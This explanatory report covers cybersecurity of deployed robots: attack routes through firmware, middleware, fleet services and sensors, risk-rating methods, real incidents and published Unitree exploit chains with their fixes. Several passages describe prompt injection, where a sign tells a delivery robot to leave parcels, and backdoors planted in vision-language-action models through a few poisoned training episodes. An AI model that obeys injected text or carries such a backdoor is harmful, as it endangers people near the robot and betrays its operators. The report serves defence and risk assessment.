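# Cyberattacks and data poisoning against deployed robots: possible damage and how to prevent it

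## The parts of a deployed robot and the ways to attack it

A deployed robot is a machine with sensors, computers and motors that works outside the laboratory, in places such as homes, factories and streets, and usually has a network link to its maker or operator. Robot cybersecurity aims to stop outsiders from steering the robot, spying through it or disabling it. An attacker can target the robot's software, the online service that manages it or the signals its sensors pick up. An attacker can also use data poisoning, which means tampering with the recordings engineers use to train the robot's models. Robot cybersecurity differs from ordinary computer security because a robot's software controls physical movement, so false data can make the robot hit a person.

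*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots that run learned models, divides a robot into four layers. The bottom layer contains the sensors, motors and power supply. The second contains the operating system, the drivers and the middleware, the software that carries messages between the robot's programs. The third contains the programs for perception, planning and control, and the top layer contains the cloud services, software updates and training data. Commands mostly travel down through these layers, and sensor readings travel up.

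### From a phone to a wheel

A delivery robot, for example, might be a knee-high box on wheels with a short arm. It carries parcels from a depot to front doors. A dispatcher taps an address in an app on her phone, and the app sends the order to the fleet service, the cloud or on-site system that a maker or operator uses to monitor, command and update many robots.

The service should check who is sending the command (authentication) and whether that sender may command this particular robot (authorisation). If it only authenticates senders, any customer with a genuine login can command other customers' robots. The number of robots they can command depends on the credential scope, meaning the set of robots that one key, password, certificate or token can reach.

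In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, and mapped its software. He works for Alias Robotics, a robot-security company, and examined only this model. Commands and data can reach the G1 through MQTT, a protocol for exchanging short messages via a central server; through WebRTC, the technology behind video calls in a browser; or through Bluetooth from a nearby phone. The G1 also sends data out through its status and update programs, which keep connections to outside servers open even if the owner never opens the app.

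The order arrives at an onboard computer that runs the firmware, which is the software a maker installs on the robot's computers, from the boot code to the motor control. The G1 has two such computers. A supervising program starts about twenty other programs, with networking and updates first and motion control near the end.

These programs exchange messages through ROS 2, a free robotics toolkit, which uses a messaging standard called DDS. A program publishes messages on a named topic, and every program that subscribes to the topic receives them. In the delivery robot, the planner publishes a speed and a direction. The motor controller subscribes, works out how much current each wheel needs, and turns the wheels. DDS has a security extension, but a developer has to switch it on. Without it, the motor controller has no way to check whether a speed message came from the planner or from another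 program on the same network.

More generally, authentication at one layer does not automatically extend to the next, as Sabouri (2026) points out in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*. The dispatcher's password protects the connection from phone to cloud but may not protect the one from planner to motors.

An attacker who can only delay messages, without reading or changing them, may still be able to knock over a legged robot. A quadruped corrects its balance between 100 and 1,000 times a second. Sabouri considers a delay of 50 to 200 milliseconds acceptable for ordinary hand-held driving, but warns that 50 milliseconds can be enough to make a robot miss its footing on stairs.

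### From a camera image to a decision

When a child steps off the kerb in front of the delivery robot, the camera turns light into a grid of numbers, and a driver passes the grid to the middleware. A detection model marks one region of the image as a person. Another program estimates the robot's surroundings by combining this detection with the robot's estimated position and distances from the LiDAR, a sensor that times reflected laser pulses. Engineers call the steps from raw readings to this estimate the perception pipeline. The planner then detects that a person is in the robot's path and publishes a speed of zero.

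The planner's only information about the street is a list of objects and their positions. If a false object enters at the sensor and no intermediate step rejects it, it reaches the planner in the same form as a real one.

Some newer robots replace most of the pipeline with a single VLA model (vision-language-action), which turns camera images and a worded instruction into robot movements. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, describe a small open one that drives a table-top arm. In their notation

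θ(o_w, o_o, p, s) = A

where o_w and o_o are images from a wrist camera and an overhead camera, p is the instruction, s is the present position of six joints, and A is a short series of joint positions that the arm executes in order. Engineers train such a model on episodes, each of them one recorded demonstration of a task. Suppose a VLA model moves the delivery robot's arm, so that a customer can write "leave it behind the planter". The model produces no list of objects that an engineer could test against a rule, so most practical checks have to go on what enters the model or on the movements that come out.

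### Which robots are in use, and how they connect

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, publishes the most widely used counts of robots. Its *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (September 2026) reports that almost 34.2 million consumer robots and almost 250,000 professional service robots were sold in 2025. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026) reports 5 million industrial robots in operation, with more than 600,000 installed in 2025.

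| Kind of robot | IFR figure for 2025 | Usual path for commands |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuums and lawn mowers | Most of the 34.2 million consumer robots sold; no separate count | Phone app, home Wi-Fi and the maker's cloud, often with Bluetooth for set-up |
| Warehouse and delivery vehicles | 117,500 sold, under transport and logistics | Wi-Fi or a mobile network to a fleet service |
| Industrial arms | 5 million in operation | Cable to a controller, then the factory network |
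| Quadrupeds | No separate count | Hand-held controller, tablet or VR headset over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth; sometimes the maker's cloud |
| Humanoids | About 7,000 sold, counting only those above 140 cm | App, Bluetooth and cloud, frequently with a human operator at a distance |

The industrial figure is the number of robots in operation, while the others are one year's sales. The service-robot totals come from a sample of 238 suppliers. IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry and strongly discourages comparing them between editions. The humanoid count leaves out smaller machines such as the G1.

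For security, the right-hand column matters at least as much as the middle one. Home robots are by far the most numerous, and nearly all of one maker's machines depend on the same cloud, so a single mistake there can affect many homes. Quadrupeds use public radio spectrum, which anybody nearby can listen to or jam. Isolated cells traditionally protected industrial arms, but that protection is weakening. Process Online's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026* describes factory control systems merging with office IT through real-time data exchange. Renting also encourages connectivity, because a supplier has good reason to keep a live connection to a robot it rents out. IFR reports that robots-as-a-service is already the dominant business model in the United States for transport and logistics robots.

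### Flaws and their labels

A vulnerability is a weakness in design, code or settings that lets someone do something the owner has not permitted. When the maker or whoever found the vulnerability discloses it, it may receive a public identifier called a CVE. Most CVEs have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, where 7 to 8.9 is "high" and 9 or above is "critical".

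Mayoral-Vilches lists several flaws that affect the G1's main processor or the software that commonly runs on it. A camera driver fault that could stop the camera software is rated medium, a memory fault in another driver high, and a fault in start-up code critical. The list also includes a weakness in secure boot, the mechanism that should refuse altered firmware. He rates it critical, although it has no CVE. A maker with no CVEs may have excellent software, or it may be that no one has looked for flaws.

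Another limit of the base score is that it measures loss of secrecy, integrity and availability in software but ignores the robot's weight, its speed and the people near it. A medium-severity flaw that freezes the camera is a nuisance on a video doorbell but could be much worse on a delivery robot crossing a road.

Many attackers aim for root access, which is full administrator control of a computer inside the robot. With it, they can usually read the sensors, replace programs and send any message to the motors.

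### Four routes, one delivery robot

An attacker can take over a robot's software, for example by using a flaw in a delivery robot's Bluetooth service to gain root access. The attacker needs a vulnerability they can reach by radio, over a shared network, through a port under the lid, or over the internet if a service is exposed there. The attack can take effect immediately or whenever they choose. The robot's perception offers no defence because the attacker doesn't need to deceive it. Feng and colleagues trace a case in which an unauthenticated program joins the DDS network, publishes a false speed, and sends the motors past their safe range without involving the planning software. Some flaws are also wormable, meaning that one compromised robot can compromise others without human help. Sabouri notes that researchers have demonstrated this over Bluetooth on quadrupeds.

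An attacker can misuse the fleet service without exploiting any flaw in the robot. With a stolen dispatcher's password, a leaked key or a customer account that the service doesn't properly restrict, they can send an ordinary command from another continent, and the robot will carry it out. The command normally takes effect as quickly as a legitimate one, and the attacker can reach every robot that the credential covers. If the account can also publish updates, the attacker can install altered firmware across the fleet, unless the robots check for a signature that the account cannot produce.

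False inputs at run time need no login. The attacker has to put something where the robot will sense it, and there are several ways to do so:

- Sensor spoofing feeds a sensor a false physical signal so that it reports something untrue. Well-timed laser pulses, for example, can add points to a LiDAR's picture, and the delivery robot brakes for an obstacle that does not exist.
- An adversarial input is an image, object or sound made to cause a trained model to err. The camera works perfectly and reports a patterned sticker faithfully, but the detection model then misses the pedestrian beside it.
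- Prompt injection is text or speech from an outsider that a language-driven robot treats as an instruction, such as a sign on a gate telling the delivery robot to leave every parcel there.

The effect appears within moments and usually ends when the signal stops, though a wrong position or a corrupted map can remain afterward.

Poisoned training data has no effect until engineers train a model on it and install that model, which may take months. The attacker adds or alters episodes in a dataset that the delivery company will later use, perhaps a public one, without going near a robot. Some poisoning makes the model generally worse. A more careful attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in the presence of a particular signal, called the trigger. The arm then puts parcels down correctly in every test but fails when the trigger appears in a delivery note. Bühler and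 Schutera made such a backdoor work on a real arm with only a few poisoned episodes among hundreds of clean ones.

A strange object or phrase in front of a robot can trigger a backdoor or be an adversarial input, so people often confuse the two. An attacker has to plant a backdoor in the model beforehand, and retraining from a clean starting model on clean data should remove it. An adversarial input exploits mistakes that a model makes even after training on clean data, so cleaning the dataset may not help.

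Feng and colleagues group attacks a little differently, into three chains (sensor spoofing, middleware compromise and contaminated data), which they call illustrations rather than a complete classification. They put a compromised update channel in the same chain as poisoned data because both start in the cloud-and-data layer. Separating the two seems better for deciding who has to fix what, because a signature check can stop a forged update but will accept a model that the company itself trained on bad data and then signed. Real attacks may also combine routes. In one of the survey's examples, prompt injection triggers a backdoor planted earlier through poisoned data.

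### Safety is not security

Safety means protection from accidents, while security means protection from deliberate attacks. Feng and colleagues note that Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both, and that in robots accidents and attacks often have the same consequences. For example, a stray reflection or an attacker's laser can make a robot detect an obstacle that isn't there and stop suddenly. The distinction still matters because engineers' calculations depend on the cause.

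Before selling a robot for work near people, a maker may write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the robot is acceptably safe for a stated use. Much of the method comes from functional safety, the discipline behind the standard IEC 61508. Functional safety deals with random hardware failures and software design errors, and neither category includes deliberate attacks.

Suppose the delivery robot has two obstacle sensors, and each misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, both sensors fail together once in 100 million encounters, and an engineer writing a safety case could reasonably accept that rate. But an attacker with root access to the computer that reads both sensors can discard both readings at will. The failures are then no longer independent, and the one-in-100-million figure can't be used to estimate how often an attacker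 will cause them.

An attacker can also choose when and where a fault happens, whereas a random fault is as likely in an empty car park as at a school gate. Random faults usually affect one robot at a time and often produce nonsensical values that a plausibility check will catch, but an attacker can repeat a fault across a fleet and send values that look normal.

The older safety work is still useful. Feng and colleagues consider mechanical interlocks and limits on contact force still necessary in robots that run learned models. A safety-rated controller is a separate, certified circuit or computer that can stop or limit the robot whatever the main software commands. A speed limit set in this controller protects against intruders as well as faults, as long as the intruder cannot change the controller's settings or falsify the sensor data it relies on.

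## Estimating the damage an attack could do

An operator with a hundred robots and a small security team can't fix every weakness at once, so it has to work out which attacks would do the most harm and how easily someone could carry them out. Carmakers do this with threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), a method from the car cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434. TARA suits robots fairly well, since a car is also a heavy machine with sensors, onboard computers and a link to its maker. Analysts using the standard rate harm to road users, so for a robot they have to rate harm to the people around it instead.

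### From a list of parts to a ranking

The analyst starts by listing what the robot can move, see, hear and connect to, and what it stores. A hypothetical robotic lawn mower, for example, can drive and spin its blades. Its cameras see the garden and sometimes the kitchen window, but it has no microphone. It connects to the home Wi-Fi, a mobile network and the maker's fleet service, and it stores data such as the Wi-Fi password, its location and the credential it uses to log in to the fleet service.

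Next the analyst writes damage scenarios, each describing harm to somebody, such as "the mower runs over a child with its blades turning". It is better to write these before looking at flaws, because an analyst who starts from published flaws will probably overlook harms that nobody has demonstrated. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) distinguishes the damage scenario from the threat scenario, which is its potential cause. Here the threat scenario is that someone sends the mower driving commands without the owner's permission.

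The analyst then traces attack paths, the series of steps an attacker could take to cause the threat scenario. An attacker might buy the same model, extract its fleet-service credential and, if that credential works for every mower, command them all. Another might log in with one owner's stolen app password and command one mower.

Each path gets a feasibility rating on four levels, from very low to high. ISO/SAE 21434 gives three example rating methods, which *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) compares. The most detailed method adds up points for the obstacles an attacker faces, so a low total means an easy attack. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The table below applies the standard's points to the extracted credential. The levels for the mower are assumptions.

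| Obstacle | Range of points | One credential works for all mowers | Each mower has its own credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several experts) | One expert: 6 | One expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (strictly confidential) | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access to the machine | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | Attacker's own mower: 0 | Victim's mower: 10 |
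| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built tools) | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | | 10, high feasibility | 20, low feasibility |

The totals differ only because of access. If all the mowers share a credential, the attacker can study their own mower for as long as they like, but if each has its own, they have to open the victim's mower without anyone noticing.

An attacker could still use the stolen password. That path might score 5 points (up to a week, a proficient attacker and easy access), which is high feasibility. When several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard suggests using the highest rating, so separate credentials alone would not lower the scenario's rating.

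The analyst also rates the severity of each damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories: safety (injury), financial (property damage), operational (loss of service) and privacy (spying). An attacker can also use a robot to get at laptops and other devices on the owner's network, and the severity of that damage depends on what else is on the network. The standard has no category for this, but it lets an organisation add one, which seems worth doing for robots.

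A matrix then combines severity and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. In *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), severe damage with high feasibility gives 5, while moderate damage with high feasibility and major damage with medium feasibility both give 3. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) works through a case in which major damage and high feasibility give 4. With assumed ratings, the mower's list might look like this:

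| Damage scenario | Kind of damage | Severity | Feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steers the mower at a person with its blades turning | Injury | Severe | High | 5 |
| A stranger watches the family through the camera | Spying | Major | High | 4 |
| An attacker uses the mower to get into the owner's laptop | Network foothold | Major | Medium | 3 |
| Someone drives the mower through flower beds and a garden cable | Property damage | Moderate | High | 3 |
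| An attacker stops every mower of this model for a week in May | Loss of service | Moderate | High | 3 |

Three scenarios tie at 3, which is unsurprising on a five-point scale. Counting the households affected is one way to break the tie, and would put the outage first.

The operator then decides whether to avoid each risk by removing a feature, reduce it with a protection, share it (with an insurer, for example) or accept it. An operator that accepts a risk because of an assumption, such as "nobody can reach this port", should write the assumption down and check from time to time that it still holds.

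### How the ratings can mislead

The simplest of the standard's three rating methods considers only whether the attacker comes in over the internet, from nearby, from within the machine or by physical contact. Breier and Hou show that this method gives every attack that requires physical contact a very low rating, however weak the protection. The method based on CVSS does the same. Both methods would rate the shared mower credential as a very unlikely target, because the attacker has to open a mower to get it, and would give the injury scenario through that path a risk value of 2. The points method gives it a 5. An analyst who uses one of the two quicker methods should check by hand for any secret that many robots share.

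The points method has the opposite weakness, because its result depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions. Breier and Hou rated one hardware attack, which disturbs a chip with electromagnetic pulses, under different assumptions about the attacker and how much about the attack was public. The ratings covered all four feasibility levels, and the risk value for major damage ranged from 1 to 4. Much of this variation depends on whether the method has been published, since the first attacker may need months to develop a method that others can then copy in days.

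AI tools may similarly be lowering the points a rating gives for expertise. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to look for flaws in a lawn mower, a powered exoskeleton and a window cleaner. According to IOActive (2026), a security consultancy whose researcher contributed to the paper, the agent received only the product's name and access to the robot. The firms behind this work sell security services, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Still, a rating that assumed a robotics expert two years ago needs review. Every rating should include its date and a description of the assumed attacker.

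### Evidence for the five kinds of damage

Ratings also need evidence that the damage can happen. This evidence falls into three grades, from strongest to weakest: malicious use in the wild, demonstration on a real robot, and simulation only. The lowest grade can include attacks worked out on paper. Very few malicious cases have been confirmed. Two are reasonably well documented, and the attacker controlled a robot in only one of them.

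That case is the takeover of Ecovacs robot vacuums in May 2024. Within a week, strangers got into at least three Deebot X2 machines in Minnesota, Texas and California, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*. Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard broken sounds from his vacuum, opened the app and found a stranger using the live camera and the remote control. He changed his password and restarted the machine. Gizmodo's *Hacked Robot Vacuums Across the U.S. Started Yelling Slurs* reports that it soon moved again, and a voice shouted racist abuse through the speaker in front of his son. heise online's *Vulnerability in Evovacs vacuum robots allows remote control by hackers* reports that a vacuum in Los Angeles chased a dog. All three outlets rely on reporting by ABC News in Australia, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

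Ecovacs blamed the hacking of its robot vacuums on credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords leaked from other websites. Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024) argues that a password alone should not have been enough, because the camera also required a four-digit PIN. The phone app checked the PIN but the server did not, so someone who controlled the app could get past it. Two researchers had demonstrated this flaw in 2023, and one of them thought Ecovacs's first fix was inadequate. The solution is for the server to check the PIN before it opens the video feed.

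Spying gets the highest grade because of the Ecovacs case. Swenson learned of the intruder only because the intruder wanted him to, and an intruder who stayed quiet could have kept watching. The true number of such cases could be much higher than three, but there is no good way to estimate it.

The other malicious case happened on a Swiss dairy farm in November 2023. Criminals encrypted the data on a computer connected to Vital Bircher's automatic milking system and demanded about $10,000. NC State Extension's *Milk Cow dies in Data Hostage Case* explains that parts of the system could go on milking without the computer, although the attack is sometimes retold as hackers seizing a milking robot. Bircher lost recent breeding records for a herd of more than 70 cows, which contributed to a delay in noticing a problem with a pregnant cow. The calf died before birth, and a vet later had to put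 the cow down. Bircher put his loss at about 6,000 Swiss francs, including a new computer. So there is evidence of malicious attacks causing property damage and lost service around a robot, but not of an attacker using the robot itself to break things. A backup disconnected from the farm network would have preserved most of the records.

The best evidence that an attack could injure someone is a demonstration on a real robot. The security researcher Andreas Makris, in Germany, steered a Yarbo mower in the United States with a person in its path, according to the summary in OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers*. The demonstration is also evidence that an attacker could damage property, such as a flower bed. The OECD's incident monitor lists physical injury among the harms, although the AI-generated summary describes a near miss. The monitor also includes real crimes,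 such as the one in OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025), so anyone counting its entries needs to separate crimes from demonstrations. These sources contain no confirmed case of an attacker injuring someone through a hijacked robot.

The evidence that a hacked robot can give an attacker a foothold in its owner's network also comes from a demonstration, and attacks on other kinds of device strongly support it. SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers* reports that Makris's access to Yarbo mowers exposed owners' Wi-Fi passwords and would have let him use the mowers in a botnet, a group of hijacked devices under one attacker's control. Criminals routinely use other household electronics in botnets. Help Net Security's *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (2026) reports that the security company Zscaler blocked more than 7.4 million malware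 transactions involving connected devices in the year to August 2026. Routers and cameras received over 93% of the attacks on specific types of device. Robots do not appear among the leading targets, but a robot vacuum with a camera, a small computer and a Wi-Fi link has much in common with a security camera.

In a SANS Institute survey, 44% of respondents named internet-reachable devices as a way into industrial networks, up from 33% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). OT, or operational technology, means the systems that run plant equipment. The survey figures cover industrial devices generally, so they don't show what share of attacks came through robots.

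Researchers have demonstrated loss of service on industrial robots. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) presents Akerbeltz, research ransomware that encrypts and locks collaborative arms, which work beside people in factories. The possibility of a malicious shutdown of a whole fleet is so far only inferred from shared credentials and common software. The inference is reasonable, but it belongs in the lowest grade of evidence.

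Simulations and assessments done on paper can still help an analyst find attack scenarios. At the DEF CON 34 hacker conference, the security company VicOne ran a contest in which teams attacked simulated robots through poisoned models, misleading images and weak cloud interfaces. In *SoK*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) scored 39 known attacks against 35 defences for three humanoids. They tested the scoring with Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs. This can show whether a ranking is stable, but not whether an attack would work on the actual robot.

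### Why counts of flaws are not attack rates

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to DEF CON, launched an open database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports the first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November. Of 1,134 assessed records, 897 (79.1%) describe flaws that someone could attack over a network or from nearby, for instance by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only 8 require touching the hardware. However, at least 642 of the 897 are not specific to robots, since the robot-specific group has only 255 records.

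Of those 255 robot records, 167 (65.5%) describe flaws that an attacker could use over a network with no login and no action by the user. The community found confirmation of a fix for 127 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. Makers may have fixed some of the other 128 without saying so. The community judged that 81 of the 255 (31.8%) could have serious physical safety effects.

That last figure is the most subjective, and the community stresses that it comes from its own analysis, not from proven attacks. VicOne helped to build the database, and the community's profile on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, names the researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7 as organisers of the community's robotic hacking village. VicOne is a subsidiary of the security company Trend Micro, according to The Robot Report, and it sells protection for robots. It therefore benefits if buyers worry about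 robot flaws, though this doesn't make the judgement wrong. Buyers should ask which of the 81 records affect their model, and whether the effect depends on a tool or speed that their robot has.

There is also no universal score to check such a judgement against. CVSS leaves out physical harm. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, which describes an earlier collection of robot flaws, proposes a separate score, RVSS, that takes safety into account.

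A database of flaws alone can't give an attack rate, the number of attacks per robot per year, because it contains neither the number of attacks nor the number of robots. The number of flaws in it depends partly on how many researchers are looking and which robots they can afford to buy. Each flaw also counts as one record, whether or not anyone has tried to exploit it. For example, a flaw in the software of Universal Robots' collaborative arms has a CVSS score of 9.8 and can be exploited without a login, yet the US cybersecurity agency CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting it when it became public, according to TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot*. By contrast, Zscaler recorded attempts to exploit a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys routers.

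The 167 figure still helps rate feasibility. If a flaw on that list affects a robot and the attacker can reach the relevant port, the analyst has little reason to give points for expertise or access.

### The push and the blades

Some simple physics helps with the severity rating. The Yarbo mower weighs over 200 pounds, or about 90 kg. Assume that it drives at 1 metre per second, a slow walking pace. Its kinetic energy is

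E = ½ × m × v² = ½ × 90 kg × (1 m/s)² = 45 J

which is about the energy of a 4.6 kg weight after a fall of 1 metre. A standing adult who can stumble backwards absorbs only part of it, roughly 20 J if the adult weighs an assumed 75 kg and the two move on together. A person with their back to a wall could take all 45 J, and the motors would go on pushing afterwards.

Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so an attacker who doubled the mower's speed to 2 metres per second would quadruple its energy to 180 J and lengthen its stopping distance. At the assumed speed of 1 metre per second, the push could bruise an adult or knock over a small child. That might justify a rating of moderate or major, depending on who uses the garden.

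The mower's blades are more dangerous than its push. A blade concentrates force on a thin edge, and its motor replaces the energy it loses with each cut, so it can cause a severe injury even when the mower is barely moving. The 45 J figure therefore doesn't indicate how much harm the blades can do. The analyst should list the blades and the wheels separately, because a limit on driving speed doesn't stop the blades.

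### How many people one credential can endanger

The risk value does not depend on the number of people in danger. Its safety levels describe how badly an attack could hurt someone, so one mower and ten thousand can both get a 5. To compare them, the analyst needs a second calculation:

people exposed = robots reachable × share running × share of those near a person

Suppose that an attacker can reach 11,000 mowers, that 5% of them are running, and that 1% of the running ones have one person nearby. Then 550 mowers are running and 5 or 6 people are exposed at a given moment. The assumed reach is plausible, since one engineer gained access to 6,700 DJI vacuums in February 2026, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*.

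The table shows the effect of a smaller credential scope, using the same assumed shares. The last column also assumes that what happens in one garden is independent of what happens in the others.

| Robots one credential can reach | Running at that moment | People exposed on average | Chance that at least one person is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 550 | 5.5 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.5 | 39% |
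| 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |

An attacker who sends a harmful command at random has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of endangering a person if the command reaches one robot, but is almost certain to endanger someone if it reaches 11,000.

These figures estimate exposure. Injuries would be fewer, because some people would step aside and some mowers would stop on contact if the attacker hadn't disabled that protection. The share of mowers running and the share of those with someone nearby are also uncertain. Both could be higher on a sunny Saturday, when more mowers run and more people are outside. If 20% were running and 2% of those had someone nearby, the estimate would rise from 5.5 to 44.

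An attacker can also change the inputs to the estimate. If they can start parked mowers remotely, the 5% no longer applies, and the average could rise to 110 people if 1% of all the mowers had someone nearby. If they can see through the cameras, they can wait until a person appears. Limiting each credential to one robot doesn't prevent this, because someone with a grudge against a particular household could still watch its garden and attack when a person is near the mower. But a single credential would no longer let them do this in several gardens at once, since they would need another for each additional mower.

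Spying and loss of service can happen even when nobody is near a moving robot. An attacker with a credential shared by all 11,000 mowers could disable every one of them, and could spy on all 11,000 households if the cameras work while the mowers are parked. If each mower has its own credential, an attacker with one credential could disable only one mower and spy on only one household.

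## Securing the robot's own software and local connections

Someone within radio range of a robot, or on the same network, can attack it without going through the maker's cloud. The usual ways in are the robot's Bluetooth setup link, its Wi-Fi, its web control pages, the messages between its programs, and the ports under its lid. Engineers add these for good reasons, mostly installation and repair, but often leave them open when the robot goes to a customer.

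Many of the published examples come from Unitree, the Chinese maker of the G1. Mayoral-Vilches explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that this is mainly because researchers can easily buy its robots. In his own report, he calls the G1's security design probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot so far.

### Bluetooth set-up

Robots usually have no screen or keyboard, so during setup the owner's phone sends the robot the Wi-Fi name and password over Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE), a short-range radio link. The robot has no record of an owner yet, so the maker has to decide whose messages it should accept.

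In September 2025 Andreas Makris, who also hacked the Yarbo mowers, and his fellow researcher Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn (CVE-2025-35027), an attack on this step in Unitree's Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and its G1 and H1 humanoids. It works because of three faults in a row:

1. All the robots used the same encryption key, which Unitree had written into the firmware. Anyone who extracted the key from one robot could compose messages that every other robot would accept. Makris had already made the key public in July.
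2. The identity check was weak. A robot treated a sender as its user if the sender could encrypt one fixed word with the shared key, so anyone who had the key passed.
3. The robot put the Wi-Fi name and password into a command without checking them, and ran that command with root access. NVD (2025), the US National Vulnerability Database, traces this fault to a script that restarts the Wi-Fi service. If the "password" contained a command, the script executed it. Engineers call this command injection.

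The researchers' published demonstration only restarts the robot. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could instead make the robot run a program at start-up that sends out data and prevents the owner from installing new firmware. Nottinghamshire Police in the UK had begun testing a Go2 at the time, and Makris says the force ignored his attempts to contact it.

Each fault has a known fix. For the first, the factory generates a random key for each robot, like the separate credentials in the mower example, and stores it in a protected chip. If a maker instead calculates each key from the robot's serial number to save work in the factory, anyone who discovers the formula can calculate every key.

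Requiring physical presence for pairing fixes the weak identity check. The owner presses a button on the robot, which opens set-up for perhaps two minutes, and types in a code from inside the battery compartment. The robot ignores set-up messages at all other times. Someone in the street can't press the button, but a visitor to a laboratory or showroom could, so a robot that already has an owner should also require that owner's approval before pairing with a new phone.

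To fix the injection fault, the set-up program should pass the network name and password to the Wi-Fi software as plain data, through a function that never interprets them as commands. It should also reject impossible values, such as a network name longer than the 32 bytes that Wi-Fi allows. Filtering out suspicious characters is weaker, because good passwords contain such characters and the programmer may forget one.

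Least privilege, the rule that each program gets only the rights it needs, limits the damage if the check fails. The set-up program needs to change the Wi-Fi settings, but it does not need root access or any right to move the legs. Correct input handling or least privilege alone would still have let a stranger move a Unitree robot to another Wi-Fi network, which separate keys or proper pairing would have prevented.

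Owners could do much less. Mayoral-Vilches advised them to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn Bluetooth off, but said they would need to "hack the robot to secure it for real."

### Separate keys and a careless cloud service

Giving each robot its own key protects the fleet only if the maker gives each key to the right person. UniBLEed, which security researcher Olivier Laflamme published in August 2026, shows how this can go wrong. He worked on the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists as a separate model from the standard G1. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two independent routes to root access on the computer that controls the robot's walking, one starting over Bluetooth (CVE-2026-76640) and the other from the local network (CVE-2026-76639).

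Over Bluetooth, the robot sent its key in encrypted form to any nearby device that requested it. Laflamme's write-up, quoted at length in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), explains that this looked safe because only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt the key. But the service authenticated the sender without checking authorisation, so it decrypted the key for anyone with a free Unitree account, even if that account did not own the robot.

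The same key also opened the robot's WebRTC connection and let an attacker use the Wi-Fi set-up commands, which still contained two older kinds of mistake. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that the robot copied set-up text into a script without proper quoting. This mistake let the attacker move the robot to their own network. The other mistake was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold and overwrites whatever lies next to it. The overflow gave the attacker root access.

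The G1's operating system loads programs at random memory addresses, which gave some protection against overflows because an attacker has to guess the right address. Laflamme used the local-network flaw to read it. Address randomisation is still worth having, since he had to find a second flaw to get around it, but it can't replace a length check.

Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, which stopped the attack as Laflamme had demonstrated it. An attacker who already has a robot's key, or whose account is bound to that robot, can still reach the firmware flaws. A maker in this position should therefore replace the keys as well as repair the service. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that firmware 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, blocks the attack chain, but Laflamme has not checked this.

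Both attacks are known as worms. For UniPwn, the researchers claimed that an infected robot could infect others. Laflamme did test the spread of UniBLEed, but only between two G1s in one room. The test is good evidence that one robot can infect another, but it doesn't show much about how an infection would travel through a warehouse with dozens of them. UniBLEed needed a new key from the cloud for each victim, so Unitree could break the demonstrated chain by changing its own server, which it could not do for UniPwn because that attack used a shared key.

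### The robot's own Wi-Fi and web control pages

Many robots create their own Wi-Fi network so that an operator can control them outdoors. The usual mistake is to treat anyone on that network as an authorised operator. The American company Ghost Robotics made this mistake in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use.

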